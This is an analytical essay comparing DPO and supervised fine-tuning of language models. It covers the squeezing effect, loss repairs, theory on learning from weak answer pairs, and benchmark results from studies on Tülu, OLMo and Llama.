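Ren and Danica Sutherland identified another way for probability to end up in the wrong place, which they call the squeezing effect. Pushing down one answer raises the scores of all the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely answer gains most. The effect matters most when the rejected answer was already improbable, as the invented figures below show. In both cases, training takes one step of size 1 against the rejected answer, and there is no chosen answer.

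| Answer | Rejected answer rare: before | After | Rejected answer common: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's favourite among the others | 80% | 88.7% | 30% | 43.3% |
| Next most likely | 15% | 8.7% | 15% | 18.6% |
| Third | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5% | 5.6% |
| Rejected | 0.1% | 0.02% | 50% | 32.4% |

When the rejected answer is common, its probability falls by 18 points and every other answer becomes more likely. When it is rare, it has almost no probability to lose, so the most likely answer's gain comes from the other alternatives. If the chosen answer is one of those alternatives, its probability falls too.

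In DPO, the upward push on the chosen answer offsets the squeezing wherever the two answers share the preceding text. The squeezing comes from the later tokens of the rejected answer, which follow text that the chosen answer doesn't contain. Off-policy rejected answers are the riskiest, since the model may never have been likely to write them. DPO's scaling factor doesn't reduce this risk at the start of training, because the margin is then zero for every pair, so an answer with a probability of one in a billion gets the same scaling as a common one. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, also attributes squeezing to "easy negatives" whose downward push the factor doesn't suppress enough.

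### Repairs to the loss

When DPO lowers the probability of the chosen answer, the most direct fix is to add the SFT loss on that answer to the DPO loss. DPO alone gives the same loss whether the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers are +2 and −3 or −1 and −6, because they differ by 5 in both cases. An SFT term with a weight of 0.1 raises the second loss by 0.3 relative to the first. Razin and colleagues found that such a term stopped DPO from making a model refuse fewer unsafe requests, though training only on the pairs whose two answers had the lowest similarity scores worked better.

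In the headings example, DPO's first push on the weight is +0.05 and SFT's is −2.9, so an SFT term with a coefficient of just 0.017 cancels DPO's push, and a larger one reverses it. The two terms push in the same direction if the chosen answers are better than what the model writes, but if the chosen answers are weaker, the SFT term removes the effect that lets DPO learn from them.

Anchored variants change the loss only when the chosen answer loses probability. DPOP, one of the variants that Razin and colleagues discuss, subtracts a penalty from the margin in proportion to how far the chosen answer's log-probability falls below its value under the reference model. With a penalty weight of 5, the outcome with log-ratios of −1 for the chosen answer and −6 for the rejected one has a margin of zero and a loss of 0.69, while the outcome with +2 and −3 keeps its loss of 0.474. The penalty will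 also resist any learning that has to shift probability from the chosen answer to a better one.

Length normalisation addresses a different problem: a log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so a long answer can build up a large one from tiny changes. If a chosen answer has 200 tokens and a rejected one has 600, lowering the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01 gives log-ratios of −2 and −6. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.4, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. Dividing each log-ratio by the answer's length makes them equal and brings the margin back to zero. Even with normalisation, the chosen answer can still lose probability, provided the rejected one loses more per token.

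Other proposals keep the comparison and change the training procedure. Ren first runs SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers, which moves the rejected answers out of the range where squeezing is worst before DPO begins. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to rapid movement in directions where the loss curves sharply, and uses an optimiser that avoids those directions.

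### How two weak teachers can improve a better student

Geng and colleagues prove that learning from the difference between two weak sources can work in logistic regression, a setting simple enough to analyse completely. The model makes a yes-or-no decision from a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. The inputs are random points in $d$ dimensions with no preferred direction, and a perfect set of weights $\theta^*$ labels them all correctly. A model's accuracy then depends only on the angle between its weights and $\theta^*$. Accuracy is 100% at 0°, 80% at 36° and 50% at 90°.

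Two teachers, one more accurate than the other, label each input. The student trains to prefer the better teacher's label $y_c$ (1 for yes, 0 for no) to the worse teacher's label $y_r$, with a simplified loss that has no sigmoid, beta or reference model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left(\log p_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_r \mid x)\right), \qquad -\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = (y_c - y_r)\,x$$

The student's prediction cancels, as it did in the feature model, so the update is zero when the teachers agree. Averaged over inputs, the update points in the direction of the better teacher's weights minus the worse teacher's, with both scaled to length one.

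Now suppose the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. Training on the better teacher's labels alone would drag the 80% student towards 70%. But split each teacher's weights into a part along $\theta^*$ and a part at right angles to it, which is pure error. The parts along $\theta^*$ are 0.59 and 0.31, so subtracting one teacher from the other leaves 0.28 in the correct direction. The errors don't vanish, but in many dimensions two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so the teachers' errors will seldom reinforce the student's. Writing $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosines of the three angles with $\theta^*$ (student, better teacher, worse teacher), and $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ for the error parts, the theorem guarantees improvement, given enough dimensions and suitable training settings, if

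$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 \langle e_0,\, e_c - e_r \rangle > 0$$

In this example the first term is 0.096. For randomly chosen teachers, the second term is typically around 0.2 in 10 dimensions, enough to outweigh the first, but around 0.013 in 2,000 dimensions. Geng and colleagues calculate that above 2,000 dimensions at least 90% of such teacher pairs will improve the student.

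But the improvement may be very small. With random teachers in many dimensions, the student's best attainable accuracy in the same geometry is about 80.2%. If training continues, the teachers' errors accumulate and accuracy drops towards 57%, below both teachers, so the theorem specifies how many steps to take. If the teachers' errors point in the same direction, they mostly cancel, and the student can reach about 87%. This favours taking both answers from one model family, as Olmo 3 did with its large and small Qwen models, though a language model is very different from this geometry and the result may not carry over.

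Most importantly, the theorem covers a yes-or-no problem, which has no third answer. Any probability "no" loses goes to "yes", so likelihood displacement and squeezing towards an outside answer cannot occur. The proof also assumes fixed features, evenly spread inputs and a correct rule that is linear. It implies that a wider quality gap helps more, but Geng and colleagues found that gains in language models level off. They also found that training on some pairs written by very strong models did harm while both answers became less likely. I take the theorem as proof that two poor answers can provide a useful direction for training, but not as evidence of how often they do.

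### When DPO and SFT should coincide

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why anything beyond maximising the likelihood of the data should help. They prove that the average DPO update is exactly the SFT update if the chosen answers are ordinary SFT examples, the model writes a fresh rejected answer each time, and a linear function replaces the sigmoid.

In the feature model, DPO pushes by the average chosen value minus the average rejected value, and SFT pushes by the average chosen value minus the model's own average. If the model wrote the rejected answers, their average is the model's average, so the two pushes are equal. For example, SFT on answers with three headings already contrasts 3 with the model's usual 5.9. With the sigmoid restored, the two updates still agree at the first step, up to a constant factor, because every margin is zero.

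This weakens the usual explanation of DPO's advantage, that it trains on bad answers and SFT doesn't. A rejected answer contributes to the average update only if it differs systematically from what the model would write anyway, because a judge picked it out as worse or a weaker model produced it. This is consistent with Geng and colleagues' findings, since their worse teacher is a separate source of information.

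The other equivalence in Swamy and colleagues' paper is between offline DPO, which maximises the likelihood of the recorded preferences rather than of the chosen answers, and a two-stage method. The two-stage method fits a reward model, then trains the language model on fresh samples ranked by the reward model. If the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of functions, and training finds the best solution, both methods produce the same language model. The fresh samples add no information about human preferences, because the reward model was fitted only to the original pairs.

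In practice the two routes led to different models. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise posts, using the same starting model, preference data and DPO settings for both routes. For online DPO, they generated 25 summaries per prompt and paired the one the reward model ranked highest with the one it ranked lowest. Online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher at every amount of preference data they tried. Nearly tripling the training set with extra prompts hardly helped, so the benefit did not come simply from more samples.

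Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network can learn a simple judge from limited data, and online training then searches only among models that are best according to some simple judge. Offline DPO has to learn to write summaries directly. If this is right, online training's advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing, and they tested this in two ways. For two-word summaries, online training added about one point at most. When the score was word overlap with a reference summary that the judge was not given, it added nothing. These results are decent evidence for the explanation, though both come from one task. They support online DPO over offline DPO, but the experiments did not include SFT, so they don't show how offline DPO compares with it.

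### Predictions for small edits

If the two responses in each pair differ only in the feature to be changed, DPO should change that feature and little else. If they also differ in length, tone or patterns typical of the models that generated them, DPO will amplify those differences as readily as the intended one.

DPO's advantage over SFT may be modest when developers make pairs by correcting the model's own answers, as Zhu recommends for identity. SFT on the corrected answers has the same average push as DPO at the start of training, by the equivalence above, because those answers differ from what the model already writes only in the name. DPO's updates are still less noisy, because unwanted features cancel within each pair instead of having to average out over many examples. If people or another model wrote the answers, SFT would also pull the chatbot towards their style, and DPO's advantage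 should be larger.

Beta is known as a caution setting, but it also strongly affects whether DPO can make an unlikely answer overtake a likely one. In the Athene example, the old name starts out 500 times as likely as the new one, so DPO must raise the difference in log-ratios to 6.2 to make them equally likely. With beta at 0.1, the push at that point is still 70% of its initial strength. With beta at 1, it is 0.4%, and training almost stalls before the new name takes over. A short round of SFT first would avoid this problem by raising the new name's probability, which is consistent with OpenAI's advice to run SFT before DPO.

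### Predictions for new skills

Suppose a solution depends on a step that the model takes once in a million attempts. The SFT loss on that step is 13.8, and it stays high until the step becomes likely. DPO can reduce its loss just by making the rejected step rarer, and squeezing may then move the freed probability to another wrong step that was already likely. SFT should therefore, in theory, work better than DPO when a developer has good examples of a skill that the model lacks.

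The mathematics doesn't rule out capability gains from DPO. In the formula for the ideal solution that Rafailov and colleagues started from, the odds of one answer against another are multiplied by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. A difference of 1 means that judges prefer the better answer 73% of the time. With beta at 0.1, that difference multiplies the better answer's odds by 22,000. The probability of a one-in-a-million step would therefore rise to 2%, and 256 attempts would almost certainly include it. But the pairs must contain the step, and training must get close to the ideal solution.

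DPO might also improve answers that are not in any training pair, if the difference between good and bad answers generalises as it does in Geng and colleagues' theorem. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) offers tentative support. It separates DPO's push towards chosen answers from its push away from rejected ones. On data like the training set, the push towards chosen answers produced most of DPO's effect. The push away from rejected ones had a visible effect only on unfamiliar data and later in training, and the paper suggests that this effect may help DPO generalise better than SFT.

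### Predictions for forgetting

SFT changes every feature on which its examples differ from the model's own answers, so the damage should grow with the size of those differences. Examples sampled from the model itself produce an average gradient of zero.

DPO should overwrite less than supervised fine-tuning, because features shared by the chosen and rejected answers cancel, but it gives weaker guarantees than its link to RLHF suggests. RLHF penalises drift from the starting model on whatever the model currently generates, whereas DPO's beta acts only on the answers in the dataset. Swamy and colleagues cite work showing that offline methods therefore need pairs that cover more of the model's possible answers, although they doubt that this explains the whole gap between offline and online training. The squeezing effect also implies that the model's most likely answers gain probability at the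 expense of less likely ones. Where the most likely answer is correct, pass@1 would rise, but pass@k at large k could fall on problems that the model used to solve only by an unusual route.

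## Experiments that give both methods the same answers

Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, also ran the first chosen-only control, which they called Preferred-FT, on three tasks. GPT-2-large continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier identified the more positive of two continuations. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, summarised Reddit posts. Pythia, with 2.8 billion parameters, replied to requests from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains about 170,000 conversations that each end in two answers, one of which a person preferred.

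In the summarization task, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to a human-written summary about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. The paper plots Preferred-FT's win rates but doesn't give the numbers. In the dialogue task, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the dataset's chosen answers, and DPO was the only computationally efficient method that beat them. Preferred-FT was unlikely to beat them, because a model that imitated the chosen answers perfectly would only tie.

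The dialogue comparison is also uneven. No fine-tuned Pythia existed for that task, so Rafailov's team ran Preferred-FT first and started DPO from the result, which means the DPO model had both kinds of training. The summarisation comparison is fairer, since both methods started from the same SFT model. But a program can't mark answers to either task as right or wrong, so we can't learn much about capability from them.

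### Training on answers weaker than the model's own

Geng and colleagues ran the control on newer models, tested knowledge, mathematics and programming, and chose data on which SFT should fail. They started from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which several models answered each prompt and GPT-4 scored the answers. They removed every answer from a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The highest-rated of the 14 remaining models, Vicuna-33B, had a rating of 1091, compared with 1103 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 1176 for the 8-billion-parameter one. They trained both Llamas, either with DPO on the pairs or with SFT on only the chosen answers. The larger Llama scored as follows.

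| Test | Before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 71.8 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 43.0 | 34.6 | 43.9 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 83.7 | 77.9 | 83.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (a model judges the answers) | 24.9 | 8.9 | 26.3 |
| IFEval (instructions a program can check) | 78.2 | 59.9 | 81.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 72.7 | 71.8 | 72.3 |
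| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 55.1 | 49.1 | 56.2 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 81.6 | 80.8 | 80.4 |
| Average | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

DPO finished 8.4 points ahead of SFT, mostly because SFT lowered the starting model's score by 7.8 points. DPO raised it by only 0.6. The smaller Llama averaged 57.8 before training, 54.0 after SFT and 59.0 after DPO, so improvement on the starting model accounts for only 1.2 points of DPO's 5-point lead.

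More than half of the 0.6-point improvement comes from IFEval, where a rise of 2.9 points means passing about 16 more of roughly 540 prompts. If the two models' results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.4 points. Running both models on the same prompts reduces the error by an unknown amount, and the paper gives no error bars. The improvement could be real, but this table is weak evidence for it. The drop in scores after SFT is far too large to be due to chance.

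The result depends partly on the settings. The SFT runs covered three learning rates and one or two passes over the data, while the DPO runs covered four learning rates and two values of beta. The tuning effort was divided fairly, and two passes of SFT take roughly as much computing as one of DPO. SFT with a small enough learning rate leaves the score at 63.9, so trying lower SFT learning rates would have shown less damage. It probably wouldn't have shown a gain, because the model was learning to imitate answers worse than its own.

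### Controls for the direction of the preference

Geng and colleagues tried reversed and equal pairs on a countable feature, the number of bold headings in an answer. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write answers with an exact number of headings, checked the counts with a program, and trained the same model on 16,384 examples. At test time, they asked the model for bold sections without giving a number.

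| Training | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

Training on equal pairs left the number unchanged and training on reversed pairs lowered it, so the direction of the preference caused the rise. The model that reached 81 was putting almost every word in bold, not structuring its answers better. SFT also overshot, which the simple feature model does not predict. After training on answers with nine headings, the model wrote nearly 25.

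The second controlled experiment varied general quality instead of headings. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 50,000 prompts, always taking the most likely next token, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the same prompts. The larger model then trained with DPO to prefer its own answers over the smaller model's, so no chosen answer was better than what it could already write. This raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it on reversed pairs instead lowered the score to 63.2, and SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7.

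Answers built from the most likely token at every step aren't a representative sample of what a model writes, and training on them narrows its output. Geng and colleagues suspect that this kind of overfitting explains the last result, which is otherwise odd because SFT on a model's own samples should not change the model on average.

A gain of 0.4 points is small, and the evidence for it is mostly its consistency across tests. The researchers chose their settings using only GSM8K, and scores rose on six of the other seven tests. If each score were independently as likely to rise as to fall, at least six of the seven would rise about 6% of the time. IFEval rose and BIG-Bench Hard fell in both the forward and reversed preference runs, so not every change reflects the quality gap. The two runs finished 1.1 points apart, which is the better estimate of the effect of preference direction.

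### The large run on Tülu 3

DPO's gains were much bigger when Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model that had been through SFT but not preference training. The developers of Tülu 3 built their preference pairs from answers by strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts, about 265,000 after removing duplicates, and replaced all the answers. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected ones, without a judge to score them. Generating this data took about 6% of the computing used to generate the original data.

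| Test | Tülu before DPO | Qwen 3B, the chosen writer | Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.1 | 69.5 | 69.4 |
| PopQA (facts about entities) | 29.6 | 15.7 | 31.7 |
| MATH | 31.2 | 63.1 | 42.6 |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.2 | 17.8 | 36.1 |
| IFEval | 71.3 | 64.0 | 78.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 69.2 | 57.6 | 69.4 |
| DROP (questions on a passage) | 61.2 | 31.5 | 62.0 |
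| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 57.2 | 57.7 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 90.5 | 84.4 |
| HumanEval+ | 79.8 | 87.4 | 81.7 |
| Average | 57.2 | 57.5 | 63.4 |

The official Tülu 3 model, trained with DPO on the expensive pairs, averages 63.0 on the same tests. The 0.4-point difference is not meaningful, because both teams picked their best run from several random seeds. The 6.2-point gain over the starting model is too large to be explained by lucky seeds.

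AlpacaEval 2 accounts for about a third of the rise. Scores on the other ten tests still went up by 4.4 points on average. MATH, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and IFEval scores rose a lot, while scores on reading comprehension, reasoning puzzles and programming barely changed.

Calling the Qwen answers "weak" could mislead. Qwen 3B beats Tülu on seven of the eleven tests and scores twice as high on MATH. Its average only matches Tülu's because it does so badly on DROP, PopQA and BIG-Bench Hard. Part of the 11-point rise in mathematics could therefore come from ordinary learning from a better teacher, which SFT can also provide.

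Better evidence comes from tests where the teacher was no better than the student, because imitation can't easily explain the student's gains. Tülu gained 7.3 points on IFEval from a teacher that scored 7.3 points below it. Geng and colleagues also trained Tülu to prefer Qwen 1.5B's answers to Qwen 0.5B's. Qwen 1.5B scores 66.2 on GSM8K, about ten points less than Tülu, yet Tülu rose from 76.0 to 79.8, which is about 50 more problems out of 1,319. Training Tülu to prefer Llama 3B's answers to Llama 1B's raised its GSM8K score by 5.5 points, and Llama 3B was also no better than Tülu.

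It is unclear whether these are gains in capability, because nobody measured pass@k before and after. In the pairs, Geng and colleagues found prompts on which Qwen 3B worked through the problem while Qwen 1.5B gave only a final answer. A model that learns from such pairs to write out its working will score higher in mathematics, even if it could already solve the problems when told to show its steps. By the definitions used here, that would be a change of behaviour.

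The result also held when the labels, the starting model or the loss changed. When GPT-4o relabelled the Qwen pairs, its labels matched the rule "the larger model is better" 80.5% of the time. Training on them gave 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the simple rule. The same Qwen pairs raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT's average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's official preference data. SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model, reached 62.4 on Tülu.

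After this training, Tülu refused unsafe requests as often as before, but its score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the official Tülu 3 pairs also lowered the score, to 79.1. Geng and colleagues point out that Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so the answers treated as better came from the model that was worse at resisting jailbreaks. That can't be the only cause, because training on the Llama pairs also cut Tülu's score, to 82.0, even though Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B. Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts, which all these datasets share, are part of the cause.

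### Chosen quality against the quality gap

Developers can spend money on better chosen answers or on a wider quality gap between chosen and rejected answers. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o score samples of the answers from 1 to 5. Tülu's average score after DPO rose with the quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Tülu got worse after training on the two datasets that paired the 72B model's answers with those of the 32B or 14B model. Both answers in those pairs are much better than Tülu's own, and both became less probable during training, so DPO may have taught Tülu to avoid good answers.

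The quality of the chosen answers also mattered, up to a point. Pairs whose chosen answers came from Qwen 1.5B gave smaller gains than their gap would predict. Once the model writing the chosen answers was about as good as Tülu, using a stronger one added little. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than Tülu, and its gains kept growing as that model got stronger. Even so, SFT on the 72B model's answers gained less than DPO with the 3B model's answers as chosen.

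That last comparison is slightly biased toward DPO. For each writer of chosen answers, Geng and colleagues reported the best result across all the writers of rejected answers paired with it. The 3B figure is therefore the best of two datasets with six settings each, while SFT had one dataset with six settings. They also mention that Tülu had already had SFT on answers from people and GPT-4o, so further SFT had less to add.

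Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion with the same starting model. They hold that the quality of the chosen answers dominates and the gap matters much less. Part of their argument is a formula. Write $\pi_c$ for the distribution of chosen answers to a prompt and $\pi_r$ for that of rejected ones. If the two are drawn independently, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

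$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

With beta at 1 and rejected answers from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi_c$, so DPO can at best reproduce the chosen answers. Pan and colleagues conclude that one shouldn't expect a model to end up much better than its chosen data. But developers often set beta near 0.1, which makes the exponent 10. An answer that is twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected then gets its odds multiplied by 1,024. The model can produce that answer far more often than it appears in the chosen data, so the formula allows the extrapolation that Geng's team observed.

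Pan and colleagues used a reward model to score several UltraFeedback answers per prompt, then built datasets that varied the quality of the chosen answers separately from the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers. When the gap was roughly constant, better chosen answers raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 21.3 to 28.4 in one comparison and from 24.3 to 33.0 in another. A wider gap with identical chosen answers raised the score only from 28.4 to 29.2 and from 31.6 to 33.0. GSM8K scores changed by at most 0.3 points when only the gap changed.

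The two teams may disagree less than it seems. Both found that widening the gap eventually stops helping. Pan's narrow gaps may already be past the point where the benefit levels off, though nobody can check this directly because the teams scored answers on different scales. Pan's poor chosen answers may also be below Tülu's own level, where Geng's team also found that quality matters. The comparison with the official Tülu 3 pairs fits this explanation less well. GPT-4o rated the chosen answers in the official pairs at 4.44 out of 5 and Qwen 3B's at 3.98, yet the two datasets gave the same average result. On AlpacaEval 2, where Pan's team saw the biggest effect of quality, the Qwen pairs did better, with 36.1 against 32.8.

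### One pair of models or many

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious problem. If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected answer, DPO can learn to tell which model wrote an answer instead of how good the answer is.

They make this precise with a guessing game. Take a feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as bold text. Let $p_c$ be the share of the chosen writer's answers that have it, and $p_r$ the share of the rejected writer's. Someone sees only this feature in the two answers and has to guess which was chosen, tossing a coin when both or neither have it. The best accuracy they can get is

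$$\frac{1 + |p_c - p_r|}{2}$$

Suppose the larger model, which writes the chosen answers, uses bold in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 20%. Someone could guess that the answer with bold is the chosen one, and flip a coin when both or neither have bold. The guess is right in the 72% of pairs where only the chosen answer has bold, and the coin is right in half of the 26% where the two match, for a total of 85%. A model in DPO training can therefore lower its loss a long way by learning to write in bold.

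More data from the same two models doesn't help, because every new pair repeats the same clue. Averaging over the whole dataset can also hide the clue. If the larger model uses bold 80 points more often in mathematics and 80 points less often in programming, the clue is worthless overall but 90% accurate within each subject, and a language model can easily tell the subjects apart. Drawing answers from many models weakens the clue, because a model that often uses bold is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, but it doesn't remove a style that better models share, such as writing longer answers.

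Curci and colleagues took the preference data made for OLMo2-1B-SFT, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models. They kept the prompts but regenerated the answers with one pair of models at a time, always treating the larger model's answer as chosen. Training on the original data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average on four tests by 4.80 points, from 38.75. Data from five such pairs changed it by between −0.88 and +0.67 points, with an average of −0.14. Across six other models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the original data raised the average by about 2.2 points, while data from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B lowered it by about 0.4.

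The training records fit the explanation. With single pairs, models learned to tell chosen from rejected answers much more accurately (a difference of about 27%), but their test scores stayed flat. Length was an obvious clue in some of the data, as Qwen3-4B wrote the longer answer in 82% of its pairs. The OLMo 2 pairs had no such length difference, and training on them failed anyway. On grade-school mathematics prompts, though, a simple classifier using only formatting, such as boxed answers and bullet points, separated chosen from rejected answers well in one OLMo 2 dataset and perfectly in another single-pair dataset. This does not prove that style caused the poor results, because the researchers never removed the style differences and retrained the models.

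They also tried using more models to write the answers. In one version, seven models from the earlier pairs wrote the answers, with the largest models writing the chosen ones. In another, they sorted nine models into three tiers by test scores and drew the chosen answer from a higher tier than the rejected one. These are the average changes over the four models they trained on all versions, calculated from their results.

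| Source of the pairs | All seven tests | IFEval | Other six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pairs, average of five | +0.41 | +1.47 | +0.24 |
| Seven models, larger ones chosen | +0.65 | +2.70 | +0.31 |
| Nine models, higher tier chosen | +1.01 | +6.60 | +0.08 |
| Original data, many models and a judge | +2.54 | +9.53 | +1.38 |

Adding writers helped, but almost entirely on IFEval. IFEval was also one of the three tests used to sort the nine models into tiers, so the pairs in that version differ by design in how well they follow instructions. Curci and colleagues are right that no test question leaked into the training data, but it is still unclear whether diversity or the new ranking produced the gain. The original data's remaining lead could come from the judge, more varied writers, or both, since that data differs from the single pairs in both respects.

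These results conflict. Geng's Qwen 2.5 pair raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT by 5 points, but none of Curci's five pairs improved its smaller relative. Curci and colleagues did not test the Qwen 2.5 pair, and the pair they used most differs from it in the relative length of chosen and rejected answers. In Geng's data the chosen answers were slightly shorter on average, 709 tokens against 777, so the student could not fit the data simply by writing more. The size of the student could matter too. Curci's team also found that learning rates that worked for the original data badly damaged models trained on single pairs, so they extended their search to lower rates. Training a 1-billion-parameter and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo on both sets of pairs would do much to resolve the conflict. For now, relying on a single pair of models is risky, because it has worked with some pairs and not with others. The developers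 of Olmo 3 guarded against this risk by using judged pairs as well.

### When the chosen answers are good

Most of these comparisons put SFT at a disadvantage because they train it on answers no better than the model's own. Pan and colleagues instead trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on the best available answer to each UltraFeedback prompt, and used those same answers as the chosen answers in several DPO datasets. The table shows results from two of their experiments. Each figure is the average of three runs.

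| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 | 54.5 |
| SFT on the best answers | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 | 61.6 |
| DPO, best over the model's own current answers | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 | 62.4 |
| DPO, best over second-best | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 | 62.0 |
| DPO, best over worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 | 64.3 |

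SFT alone gets 7.1 of the 9.8 points that the best DPO run gains. When the rejected answers come from the model itself as it trains, DPO scores almost the same as SFT, as expected from the mathematics of the two losses. Rejecting the worst answers adds points that SFT can't get, about 3 on MMLU and IFEval and 5 on TruthfulQA, but less than 1 on GSM8K. The pattern is the same but weaker on Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, where SFT scores 55.2 and DPO with the worst answers rejected scores 56.6.

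Pan and colleagues stress that the rejected answers matter little, which is a fair reading of the AlpacaEval 2 results but understates the effect of those answers on the five-test average. Using the worst answer instead of the second-best as the rejected one raises that average by 2.3 points. Improving the chosen answer from the second-lowest level to the best, with the worst still rejected, raises it by 4.4 points, but this also widens the gap between the two answers.

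For a model that has finished SFT and has good answers to learn from, DPO's advantage over more SFT appears to be 1 to 3 points on these tests. The 8-point lead on UltraFeedback-Weak is mostly due to SFT being trained on bad data. The smaller advantage also depends on the starting model, because Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already gained much of what SFT offers but had not yet been trained with DPO. These experiments therefore don't show how well DPO would work in place of SFT on a base model.

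These trials also don't cover models trained to reason at length before answering. Curci and colleagues mention one follow-up that applies the single-pair method to reasoning models, *Decomposing the Delta* by Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026).

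## Experiments in mathematics and factual accuracy with the model's own answers

In most of the comparisons so far, other models wrote the answers, so DPO could gain from a better teacher or go wrong by copying a teacher's style. Having the model write both the chosen and the rejected answers avoids both problems. The developer then needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones, which a program can do in mathematics.

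### Learning from right and wrong attempts

The procedure is a loop:

1. The model writes perhaps 30 solutions to each training problem, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A program marks each solution right or wrong by its final answer.
3. The developer pairs right solutions (chosen) with wrong ones (rejected).
4. DPO trains the model on the pairs, with the current model as the reference.
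5. The new model writes fresh solutions, and the loop starts again.

Rejection sampling, an older method, runs SFT on the model's correct solutions and discards the wrong ones. STaR, a well-known version, also shows the model the correct answers to problems it got wrong and asks for reasoning that leads to them.

Throwing the wrong solutions away loses less information than it seems to. Take the simple feature model from the section on the two losses. Suppose the model solves a problem in a share $p$ of its attempts, and write $R$ and $W$ for the average features of its right and wrong solutions. SFT pushes by the features of its examples minus the model's own average, which gives

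$$R - \left[pR + (1-p)W\right] = (1-p)(R - W)$$

DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers also updates the model in the direction $R - W$, so at the first step the two methods differ only in the size of the update. They diverge later because DPO can overshoot.

### Three tests on Llama 2

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, compared the two approaches on Llama-2-70b-chat, a model that is now very old. For GSM8K they used its roughly 7,500 training problems, 30 solutions per problem and up to 60,000 pairs per round. They also added the dataset's human-written solution to the right ones, so even a problem that the model never solved could contribute pairs. Their own method adds an SFT term to the DPO loss, divided by the length of the chosen solution:

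$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{|y_c|}$$

The experiments use $\alpha = 1$. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved in one attempt. ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
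| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the SFT term, round 1 | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| The same, round 2 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| The same, round 3 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

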